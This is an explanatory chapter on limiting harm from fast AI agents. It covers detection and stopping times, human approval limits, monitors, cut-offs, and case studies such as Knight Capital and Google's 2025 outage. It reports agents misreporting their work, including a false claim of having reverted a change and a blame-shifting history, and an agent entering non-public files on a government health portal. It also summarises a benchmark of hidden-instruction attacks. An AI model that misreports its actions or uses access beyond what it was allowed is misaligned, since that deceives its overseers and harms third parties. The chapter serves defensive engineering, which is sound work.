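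The tests still catch 80% of faults, and in both columns about 0.4% of the changes that pass are faulty, but customers encounter ten times as many faults. To keep the number at 0.8 a week, the tests would have to catch 98% of faults. A second check that catches 80% of what the tests miss would reduce the eight faults a week to 1.6. But if it looks for the same things as the tests, it may catch none of the eight, so the shop would do better to add a different kind of check.

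### Looking at the resulting state

Web services return the standard code 200 to indicate success. Pang and colleagues point out that a 200 from a deployment service proves only that the service accepted the request. MewDesign's deployment service once accepted a request before the running software had changed, so a test at that moment would have checked the old version. The company now requires evidence of which version is running and whether it is healthy.

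They treat each piece of evidence as support for a different claim. The table applies this to the web shop.

| Evidence | What it supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | The new code works under test conditions | The code is not on the live server |
| The deployment service accepts the request | The request has arrived | The deployment is waiting or has failed |
| The live server reports the new version number | The new code is running | It crashes when an order comes in |
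| The server answers a health check | The shop is open | It charges the wrong amount |
| A test order shows the new charge | A customer at that address pays 4.90 | Customers abroad also pay 4.90 |

An agent that stops at the second row will report that the deployment is finished, and its user may have no reason to doubt the report. A reply with the wrong content can do as much harm as no reply. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if it failed to respond. During the October outage, the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

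*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) recommends checking a result by a different route from the one that produced it. For example, a spreadsheet formula may calculate something other than what its author intended, and the error shows only when another program opens the file and reads the result. The web shop's agent can confirm that its edit is in the settings file by reading the file back, but it has to look at the checkout page to see what customers will pay.

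Prisma 8 builds a check of this kind into each change. After adding a column to a table, it queries the database to confirm that the column exists, and rolls back the change if it doesn't. This works because a database can hold a change back until the check has passed, which isn't possible with an email that has already been sent.

A check that runs too early raises false alarms. During the AWS outage, an automatic health check tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy servers failed the test, and the system took them out of service, then put them back when the next test succeeded. Engineers had to turn off some of the automatic removal to recover the lost capacity. The web shop's agent could make a similar mistake if it opened the checkout page ten seconds after a restart, saw the old charge and tried to fix a change that was about to take effect. It should wait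 and check the page again before acting.

An agent may also do something harmful while correctly making the change the user asked for. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) judged task completion and safety separately. They made 328 test cases from 76 office tasks, each with a set of files and a document or other product to deliver. Four agent programs, each combined with five models, attempted every case once, for a total of 6,560 runs. One automatic checker decided whether the agent had delivered what the task required. Another judged the run unsafe if the records contained evidence, specified in advance, that the agent had attempted something prohibited or caused a prohibited consequence.

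The agents both completed the task and were unsafe in 4,344 runs, or 66.22%. This figure doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary work, because every case contained an attack, such as an instruction hidden in a file or a web page. Attempts that did no damage also counted as unsafe. Some of the completion checks required little more than a readable file.

In the study, completing a task was little indication that the agent had acted safely. 68.0% of all runs were unsafe, compared with 70.65% of completed runs. In 810 of the completed unsafe runs, Zhou and colleagues found no evidence of the violation at the point where the agent delivered its result, although they assigned evidence to stages using rules that nobody had validated by hand. A person who read only the finished document could easily have missed the problem in those runs.

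Accidental damage can go unnoticed in the same way. When the agent in the web shop deletes old orders to make its test easier to read, the checkout page still shows the delivery charge of 4.90. To catch the deletion, staff have to compare things that should not have changed, such as the number of orders and the other delivery charges, before and after the job. A script can do this for every job, but it will detect unwanted changes only in the items it is set to compare.

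### Errors that pass between components

Checking only at the end also makes a fault hard to trace, because the component that fails may have received bad data from another. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied faults in the software people use to build agents. They collected 13,602 resolved problem reports and code changes from 40 projects, sampled 385 faults and sorted them into 34 types.

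The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a data format mismatch, where one component produces data in a form that the next isn't designed to handle. Agents are prone to this because a language model's output is loosely structured, while the programs that receive it require specific formats. One project built web addresses for research papers from unchecked identifiers, and some of the addresses were invalid. Components can also fail to pass on error messages. A database tool in the sample hid errors during a deletion, so a later step would have had no indication that anything had gone wrong.

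In the web shop, an agent might request the current price of a parcel from the courier's service and receive an empty reply. The next program turns the empty reply into a zero, and the checkout offers free delivery. A test that the charge is a number would pass. If the agent's program rejected the empty reply on arrival, the staff would know at once that the problem came from the courier's service. Otherwise, they have to trace the error back through every step after they notice the free deliveries.

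Shah, Morovati and colleagues therefore recommend validating data immediately after a component generates it. They cite the finding that 61% of the faults involving structured data in their sample showed up as data or validation errors. Failures while an agent was running had several origins, which makes them harder to trace. These associations don't prove that one fault caused another. The sample also consists of problems that developers noticed and resolved, so it probably underrepresents errors like the zero delivery charge, which can pass through every component without producing an error message.

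## Working out how much harm is done before people can react

Some mistakes will get past every limit and check. The harm they do depends partly on how fast the agent works compared with how fast people can notice the problem and stop the agent.

### Two effects of speed

The faster a job is done, the more often a small error can be repeated before anyone notices it. Suppose the web shop wants to round the prices of 2,000 products to the nearest ten cents, and whoever does the job mistakenly rounds the prices before tax. A customer points this out after 20 minutes. By then, an employee who changes one price every ten minutes has got two wrong, while an agent that changes one every six seconds has got 200 wrong.

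Speed also removes the pause between choosing a command and running it, which matters even if the agent acts only once. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. An agent's program normally runs a command as soon as the model requests it, so nobody can reread and cancel it first, as an employee could before pressing Enter. This is true even if the model took longer than the employee would have to choose the command.

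These effects need different remedies. Slowing the agent down limits the number of wrong prices, but a single deletion does as much damage at one action an hour as at 600. A mandatory delay before each deletion gives someone time to cancel it.

### A formula for repeated errors

For repeated errors, a firm can estimate the harm from four quantities:

expected harm before stopping = action rate × chance that an action is harmful × harm per action × (detection time + stopping time)

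Detection time runs from the first harmful action until someone or something recognises it. Stopping time runs from then until the harm stops. The number of actions in that period is the action rate multiplied by the sum of the two times. Multiplying that number by the chance that an action is harmful gives the expected number of harmful actions, and multiplying this by the harm each one causes gives the expected harm.

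The table assumes that 1% of actions are harmful, that the errors are independent, and that detection and stopping take 20 minutes in total.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 6 | 600 |
| Actions in 20 minutes | 2 | 200 |
| Expected harmful actions | 0.02 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one harmful action | 2% | 87% |
| Expected cost at €50 per harmful action | €1 | €100 |

The firm would have to cut the 20 minutes to 12 seconds, or the error rate to 1 in 10,000, to bring the agent's figure down to the person's. Taking a minute less to stop the agent prevents as much harm as taking a minute less to notice the problem.

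The hundredfold difference applies to any 20 minutes of work. By definition, though, detection time starts at a harmful action, which adds one to each total. The person then causes an average of 1.02 harmful actions and the agent 3. On average, the agent takes its first harmful action after about ten minutes of work, and the person after nearly 17 hours.

Speed doesn't increase the number of mistakes in a given job. If nobody intervenes, a job of 600 actions will contain six harmful ones on average, whether it takes the agent an hour or the person 100 hours. But people have far more time in the slower job to find the first mistake before the second happens.

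### Where the formula fails

The formula is misleading when a single action does all the damage. Suppose one command in 100,000 deletes the shop's orders, at a cost of €500,000. If the agent runs 600 commands an hour, the formula gives an expected loss of €1,000 when people take 20 minutes to react and €50 when they take one minute. But stopping the agent doesn't bring the orders back, so unless someone can restore them, the expected loss is €5 per command, or €3,000 for each hour the agent works, however quickly people react.

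Errors are often correlated, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will repeat the same mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has misread the pricing job, and that all 200 of its changes are wrong if it has. The average is still two wrong prices per job, but 99 jobs out of 100 have none and the other has 200. The average is then a poor guide to how bad a failure could be, and a run of perfect jobs is weak evidence that the agent is safe. For planning, the shop should also calculate the harm as if every action in the period were wrong.

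Damage can also grow while it goes unnoticed. Suppose the agent sets six wrong prices an hour, and each costs the shop €3 an hour until someone corrects it. After T hours there are 6T wrong prices, which have been wrong for T/2 hours on average, so the loss is 6T × 3 × T/2, or 9T² euros. This comes to €1 after 20 minutes and €900 after a ten-hour night, so a delay 30 times as long makes the loss 900 times as large.

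### Risk per decision

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes a formula for a single decision instead of a period of time:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, for example by choosing a wrong command. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, A. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. If every faulty action that runs does harm, P(H | F, A) is the chance that no person or program stops a faulty action before it runs. The formula is therefore useful for studying the lost pause, because a pause affects P(H | F, A) even when the agent acts only once.

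The paper illustrates this with an invented lender that decides 1,000 loan applications a month. Its system gets 3% of them wrong, and each error that does harm costs $50,000. If 85% of the errors go through, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, the expected loss falls to $225,000, so reviewers who cost $100,000 a month would be well worth paying.

The two formulas can be combined because the chance that an action is harmful, which was 1% in the earlier table, is P(F) multiplied by P(H | F, A). For example, if an agent chooses a wrong action 2% of the time and half of those actions are stopped, the chance of harm is 1%. The paper includes slow detection in the level of automation, so a firm that combines the formulas has to avoid counting it twice.

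The framework assumes that the level of automation doesn't change the chance of failure. This is doubtful, as the paper acknowledges, because a firm might test an unattended system more thoroughly, or the system might meet more unusual cases because it handles more work. The paper also has no data on how the chance of harm rises with automation. The framework can still help a firm compare ways of spending money, since halving either probability halves the expected loss, but the firm has to supply the numbers.

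### Knight Capital

A 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, involved no AI but shows how much damage fast software can do while people look for the cause. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

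Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained code for a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter in this code stopped it from sending more small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

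In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

The programme started on 1 August. From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter was gone.

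In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Senior staff saw the unexpected positions building up when the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes was probably stopping time. Staff tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

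The simple formula for repeated errors would have estimated this loss poorly. The errors were correlated, because every order with the signal set off the same fault on the eighth server. The harm per trade varied, because Knight's trades helped move prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The rate of harmful actions also rose during the stopping time, when staff removed the new code.

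Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a 2010 rule on the risks of market access. In its order, the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have prevented the failure.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* also analyses the case. It puts the loss at $440 million, the maximum exposure at $500 million and the chance that a failure does harm at 0.9, and concludes that each deployment had a 98% chance of failing. This estimate is unsound because it treats one actual loss as the average over many deployments. If the failure rate had been 98%, almost every update would have caused a disaster. The paper's estimates that better testing would have cut the expected loss to $45 million, and better oversight to $74 million, also depend on assumed probabilities.

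### Complexity and coupling

The faults at Knight were much less dangerous separately. The old code had sat unused for nine years, and the missing counter had done no harm for seven. Failing to update one server would probably have been a minor fault if the new code had used a new signal.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such combinations after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. One of its two main ideas is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines as the potential for parts of a system to interact in unexpected ways that people can't see or can't immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack in between. At Knight, the orders went straight to the exchanges, and nothing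 automatically stopped them when the firm's positions grew too large.

A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, and the reverse is also possible. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so people can understand a failure even if they can't contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a dean's bad decision.

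An agent can make an existing system worse by connecting parts that nobody had thought of as connected, as when it finds a token in an unrelated file and uses it. It also removes slack by carrying out each decision immediately.

In Perrow's theory, accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. These "system accidents" can happen even when nobody has done anything seriously wrong. *Accidents, Normal* distinguishes them from the far more common preventable accidents, among which it includes the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters. Knight's failure was also preventable if the SEC is right about the double-check. Complexity and coupling help explain why the loss was so large and so hard to stop, but they don't make it inevitable.

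Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic even about complex, tightly coupled systems. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding spare parts and extra safety devices), which makes a system more complex. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its connections. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. The web shop could loosen its connections by publishing price changes once an hour instead of immediately, which would give staff time to withdraw a bad batch but would also delay correct prices.

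### Human approval as a limited resource

Asking a person to approve each action restores the pause, but it takes a lot of time. If each approval takes 30 seconds, an agent that works at 600 actions an hour needs five hours of approvals every hour, or five people approving continuously. With one person, it can carry out only 120 actions an hour.

People also find it hard to stay alert during such work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants where computers have taken over most of the operators' work, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An employee who approves an agent's actions has more to do than these observers, so the half-hour limit may not apply. But if six of the 600 actions are harmful, the employee has to notice those six while approving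 the other 594.

Keeping records doesn't guarantee attention either. Making operators write down readings was a traditional way to keep them alert, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a record of 600 approvals is weak evidence that anyone considered each action.

Bainbridge also argues that people, however alert, can't check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly. It can make a fully specified decision faster than they can and take more factors into account, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If a firm uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the job, the human monitor has, in her words, "an impossible task". If people must check the details, she says, the computer has to work at a pace and by methods they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

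Taking over from the computer is difficult too. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. In the web shop, an employee who has only been approving individual commands may not know which prices the agent has already changed or why.

### Review at one software company

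*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to human review when a software company produced far more code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI tools to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

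Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, partly for reasons other than AI. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company, they estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level increased output by about 46%. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

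The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company relied increasingly on automatic review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

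The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. These approvals weren't necessarily careless, since a good change may need no comment. But they made up most of the extra work, and they leave the least evidence that the reviewer thought about the change.

Careful review also remained slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of accepted pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved because people carefully reviewed a smaller share of its code.

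The available measures of quality didn't show a clear decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After a change labelled as AI-written, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, so the extra fixes probably reflect busier authors rather than worse code. The company accepted 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, but this is hard to interpret because the review process had changed.

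He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower or less visible damage. Their measures don't count outages, undiscovered defects or code that has become harder to maintain. A fault like the web shop's undercharged foreign parcels could go on for months without anyone reversing the change. Human reviewers may also have found few serious defects before, or the automatic reviewers may have caught as many. The data don't show which explanation is right, so they don't establish that the lost human reviews were unnecessary.

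The company is also unusual in that it placed no limits on spending for AI tools and had many new code projects. Code is easier to recover than data, so a firm that can safely let code changes through without human review shouldn't assume it can do the same with commands that delete data.

### Approving everything, approving by risk and slowing the agent

Suppose the web shop's agent carries out 600 actions, six of them harmful. The shop's rules classify 60 actions, such as price changes and deletions, as risky, and these include four of the six harmful ones.

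| Approach | Time needed for 600 actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 5 hours of an employee's time | Attention is likely to fade |
| Approve only the 60 risky actions | 30 minutes of an employee's time | Two harmful actions run without review |
| Slow the agent to 60 actions an hour | 10 hours of the agent's time | It does little unless someone is watching |

Reviewing every action works best if the employee stays alert. If the employee reviews only the 60 risky actions and catches 75% of the harmful ones among them, that stops three of the six harmful actions. Reviewing every action stops more than three only if the employee catches more than half of the harmful actions over five hours. If the employee catches fewer than half, reviewing only the risky actions prevents more harm and takes four and a half hours less.

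Approving actions by risk depends on someone knowing which ones are risky. The one-line edit that put the wrong price on the comparison site would have looked safe. The shop could reduce this problem by sending a random sample of "safe" actions for approval and moving any type that causes trouble into the risky group. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer look at.

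Slowing the agent to 60 actions an hour reduces the expected number of harmful actions in 20 minutes from 2 to 0.2. But if nobody looks until the morning, the agent still completes 600 actions in ten hours, including six harmful ones. For unattended work, a limit on the number of changes is more reliable than a limit on speed. If the agent must stop after 50 changes until an employee has checked them, even a complete misunderstanding of the task can cause at most 50 wrong changes, however long the employee takes.

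The shop can combine these methods. The agent could read product pages freely, change prices in batches of 50, and wait for approval before deleting anything. Bainbridge argues that a process whose failures develop within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response isn't possible and failure would be unacceptable. If the shop has only one copy of its orders, the agent shouldn't have permission to delete them.

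## Noticing a failure and stopping it

To notice failures sooner, a firm needs signals that change when harm occurs. It also needs a practised way to cut off the agent and anything the agent has set in motion, so that it can stop failures sooner once it notices them.

### Six signals

The table compares six signals that the web shop could use. The delays are rough, and a firm should measure its own.

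| Signal | Usual delay | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service errors | Seconds to minutes | An edit that stops the checkout page from loading | A wrong price on a page that loads normally |
| Audit log (a record of who did what) | Seconds to record, up to months until someone reads it | A deletion under the agent's account | Harm from a command that looks ordinary |
| Rules about data that must always hold | Until the next check | A fall in the total number of orders | Anything for which nobody wrote a rule |
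| Spending alerts | Hours to days | An oversized server | Harm that adds nothing to the bill |
| User complaints | Minutes to never | Customers who pay too much | Customers who pay too little |
| The agent's own report | Until the job ends | Mistakes that the agent recognises | Mistakes that it overlooks or misreports |

Rules about data are the most useful way to detect failures that produce no error message. A script could check every hour that no delivery charge is lower than what the courier charges the shop for that country. It would report the wrong foreign charge within an hour. Because it checks the live data, it also catches changes that bypassed the automated tests. However, somebody has to think of the rule, and nobody would think of one for the price-comparison site, so the first sign of trouble there would probably be a customer's complaint about the advertised charge.

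Technical signals often show that something is wrong without showing what. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language models to run networks and cloud services, and describes the weaknesses of the three main kinds of measurement. Logs, the messages that programs write as they run, contain useful detail but vary from one component to the next. Metrics, such as the share of requests that fail, are easy to collect, but different failures can produce the same numbers. Traces follow a request from one service to another, which helps locate a cause, but systems usually record only a sample of requests and sometimes lose track of one on the way. If the web shop's failed checkouts double, the staff know to look for a fault, and they will find it faster if the log lists each change with the number of the agent's job that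 made it.

### Why a monitor can't catch a nine-second deletion

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Suppose a monitor had tested the database once a minute and alerted the staff after three bad readings in a row. The first bad reading would have come within a minute of the start of the deletion and the third two minutes later, so the monitor would have alerted them two to three minutes after the deletion began and at least 111 seconds after it ended.

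If a monitor takes a reading every d seconds and sends an alert after k bad readings, the alert comes between (k − 1) × d and k × d seconds after the failure begins.

| Time between readings | Bad readings needed | Time until the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3 | 120 to 180 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 to 60 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 20 to 30 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 4 to 6 seconds |

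If a monitor takes one reading a minute and alerts on the first bad one, the chance of an alert during the nine seconds is 9 in 60, or 15%. Only the last monitor in the table always alerts the staff before the deletion ends, and it leaves them three to five seconds to react. They would also need a way to cancel a request that the hosting company had already accepted.

This calculation assumes that the database stays broken. If an agent sends 90 wrong emails in nine seconds and then goes back to normal work, the once-a-minute monitor gets at most one bad reading and never raises an alert. A count of the emails sent in the past hour would reveal the burst, because the total stays high afterward.

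A monitor can't prevent damage this fast, but an alert three minutes after a deletion still lets the staff start recovering the data sooner.

### Slow failures

Noticing a failure early prevents much more harm when the harm builds up slowly. The oversized database that Al Hasan and Biswas describe held only 35 megabytes of data in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the agent had also created duplicates of other services. The database alone cost $375 a month, or about $12.50 a day. An alert set at $50 a month would have gone off after about four days if the cost figures were up to date, and would have saved nearly all of the $2,400 that the developer noticed only after six months.

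A breach of an Australian government website also went unnoticed for months. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the US date, 18 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff found it almost 36 hours later, on 11 September.

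OpenAI therefore took at most 54 days to detect the incident, while the agency took 84. The agency's time matters more for closing the hole, because the agency ran the portal. At least 29 of the agency's 84 days passed after OpenAI had recorded the incident. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australia's prime minister said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. These delays give firms that use agents a reason to read the logs as jobs finish, and to know whom to call if an agent damages someone else's system.

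### The agent's report as evidence

An agent's own report takes little effort to get and arrives as soon as the job ends, but it can be false even about a fault that the user has just pointed out. This happened in a case from September 2025 that Al Hasan and Biswas use as their main example. A developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network, and told it to add new code without changing the existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start.

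When the developer objected, the agent claimed that it had reverted the change and that a diff, which compares the current files with the saved version, showed no changes. The changes were still there. The agent had also added a software library without checking whether it worked on Cloudflare. The library crashed the live service, and the developer had to return to an earlier version in an emergency.

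A diff is good evidence when it comes directly from the comparison tool, and developers can run one themselves in seconds. An agent's description of a diff is weaker evidence because the model generated it. To make the evidence more reliable, a firm can have the program that calls the model run the comparison and show the output directly to the user.

Other GitHub reports contain similar claims. One agent crashed a program and then produced a false history of code changes that shifted the blame away from its own edits. Another presented code as ready for production although it had 16 serious security holes. The GitHub collection can't show how often this happens. Some agents give no usable account of the damage, as in the database experiment mentioned earlier.

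When an agent reports no damage, the user should lower their estimate of the chance of damage only a little. Suppose 2% of an agent's jobs do damage, and the agent reports half of these and never reports damage that didn't happen. If it reports no damage, the chance that the job did damage is still about 1%. A report of damage is much stronger evidence, and the staff should act on it at once.

### Ways of stopping an agent

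Once staff know an agent is doing harm, they can end its process, revoke its credential or pause the queues it feeds (lists of jobs waiting for other programs). An automatic cut-off takes one or more of these steps without waiting for a person.

| Method | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the agent's process | New requests from the agent | Commands already sent, and programs that the agent started in the background |
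| Withdrawing the credential | New connections that use it | Connections already open, and access with other credentials |
| Pausing the queues | Jobs that haven't started | Jobs under way, and jobs in any queue that nobody paused |

Ending the agent's process is usually the quickest way to stop it, but servers it started in the background can keep running. In one of the GitHub reports, the agent detected that a process was already using the full power of four processor cores, but then started more servers in the background. Cancelling also doesn't undo what another service has finished. When Grigorev cancelled the first Terraform run in the DataTalks.Club case, AWS had already created some of the duplicates.

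Withdrawing a credential works even if nobody can find the agent's process. However, many databases check a password only when a program connects, so staff may also have to close the agent's open connections. If the web shop's software uses the same password, withdrawing it also shuts down the shop, which is another reason to give the agent a separate account.

Queues are easy to forget because the agent may have finished its part long before anyone notices a problem. Suppose the web shop's agent has to email 40 customers about a late parcel, but it picks the wrong list and queues 2,000 emails within a minute. The mail program sends 100 a minute. If an employee ends the agent's process after five minutes, 500 emails have gone out, and the other 1,500 will still go out over the next 15 minutes. Pausing the mail queue at the same moment would stop them.

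Many programs retry failed requests. If an agent is booking 300 unnecessary courier collections for a shop and the staff block access to the courier, the shop's software may keep trying and book the rest as soon as access returns. The staff have to delete the waiting requests before they restore the connection.

None of the three methods works on changes already copied to another system. A second database that mirrors the first will usually copy a deletion within seconds. The price-comparison site keeps its own copy of the delivery charge and will keep showing 4.90 until it gets a new figure, even if the agent has stopped.

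### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can leave the system in a worse state than either the old one or the new one. Suppose a web shop stores its prices without tax and adds 20% at the checkout, so a customer pays €12 for a product stored at €10. To switch the shop to prices that include tax, an agent first raises the stored price to €12 and then turns off the added tax. If somebody stops it between these steps, the customer pays €14.40. If the agent took the steps in the opposite order and somebody stopped it between them, the customer would pay €10 and the shop would have to pay the tax itself.

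Bilal and colleagues describe the same problem in computer networks, where updates made in the wrong order can put the network in an unsafe state before it reaches the correct one. Trying to undo a change can also create an unsafe state. At Knight Capital, staff removed the new code from seven working servers, which activated the old code on them.

Staff should stop an agent at once if each further action adds to the harm, as with wrong emails or deletions. If the remaining steps are correct and only the interruption would cause trouble, they should let the agent finish, which would take a few seconds in the tax example. When they can't tell which situation they are in, they can close the checkout while they find out, so that no customer pays a wrong price.

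Engineers can reduce the problem in advance by having the database apply either all of a group of changes or none of them, so an interruption leaves the old prices in place. This doesn't help if the tax setting is in a file outside the database. For such jobs, the plan should mark the points where it is safe to stop, and the agent's program should check at each one whether anyone has asked it to stop.

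### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Google has published the times for each stage of its 12 June 2025 outage. The outage involved no AI agent, but it shows how long a well-staffed company needs to stop a fast failure. Ventrata, whose web checkout depended on Google's service, copied Google's report onto its own status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within its usage limits. On 29 May, Google had added a new check, introducing it one region at a time. This revealed no fault because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none had occurred yet. The policy change on 12 June contained blank fields that the code couldn't handle. The database copied the change around the world within seconds (Willison, 2025, quoting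 Google's report), and Service Control began crashing in every region.

| Time from the start | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The faulty policy had reached every region |
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | The switch to turn off the new check was ready to send out |
| 40 minutes | The switch had reached all regions, and the smaller ones were recovering |
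| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public report |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control had recovered in the last large region |

Google detected the failure in two minutes at most. After its engineers knew the cause, they took about 30 minutes to stop the failure, even though Google had built an off switch into the new code as a precaution. Better monitoring could have saved a minute or two, while a switch that worked in five minutes would have saved about 25. The web shop should therefore time its own emergency stop in a practice run.

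The outage also continued after the stop. In the largest affected regions, all the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. Google's report attributes the overload to a missing safeguard, randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after each failure. Google had to slow the restarts and send some of the load elsewhere. *Google Cloud Major Outage*, a status page from another customer, TrustLayer, notes that the underlying fault had been fixed everywhere except us-central1, the region TrustLayer mainly used.

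Some of the tools for noticing and responding to the failure went down with the service. Google's public status page was down, which delayed the first report, and some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud. At the code-hosting company GitLab, the trouble started at 17:50 UTC, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Staff opened an incident at 18:06, after several alerts, and raised it to the highest severity at 18:16. They had difficulty opening Google's control page. According to GitLab, they also couldn't reach their own handbook and struggled to remember how to escalate the problem to Google. Ventrata posted its first notice about 40 minutes after the failure started and said its systems were still working. Eighteen minutes later, it reported problems with checkout orders and payments.

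The web shop can avoid part of this problem by running its monitor at a different hosting company and keeping the instructions for stopping the agent, including phone numbers, on paper.

### Automatic cut-offs and false alarms

An automatic cut-off acts without waiting for people to read an alert and decide what to do. Its main drawback is false alarms, which monitors reduce by waiting for several bad readings. Suppose 1% of readings are bad by chance, independently of each other, and the monitor takes 1,440 readings a day. If it reacts to a single bad reading, it raises about 14 false alarms a day. If it waits for two in a row, it raises about one a week, and if it waits for three, about one every two years. In practice, disturbances often last longer than one reading, so the last two rates are too low.

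How long to wait before stopping an agent depends on what the cut-off does. Suppose it only pauses the agent, a false stop costs €20 of an employee's time, and a justified stop saves €1,000. The cut-off then breaks even at 50 false stops for each justified one. If the agent has one real failure a month, stopping it at the first bad reading causes about 430 false stops for each justified one, which costs far more than it saves. Waiting for two bad readings causes about four, so the cut-off saves much more than it costs.

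The same alarm should not close the whole shop automatically if a false closure costs €5,000 in lost sales and a justified one saves €1,000, because automatic closure would then pay only if more than five in six closures were justified. The web shop could instead pause the agent automatically after two bad readings and let an employee decide whether to close the checkout.

A cut-off can also react to the agent's own activity. Bilal and colleagues propose limits on an agent's tool calls, text, time and risk, and want it to stop when it lacks required evidence or keeps getting contradictory readings. The surrounding program has to enforce these limits mechanically. They point out that a limit is guaranteed to stop the agent only if every round uses up some of it. An agent that keeps producing empty plans makes no tool calls, so it would never reach a limit on tool calls, but it would eventually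 reach a time limit. Their survey doesn't test this design.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor fails. After the June 2025 outage, Google planned to let requests through whenever a Service Control check fails. That makes sense for a usage limit, because refusing every customer does more harm than letting a few exceed their quota. But if an agent can change the web shop's orders, it is safer for the agent to pause when the monitor stops reporting, even though a fault in the monitor will then interrupt useful work.

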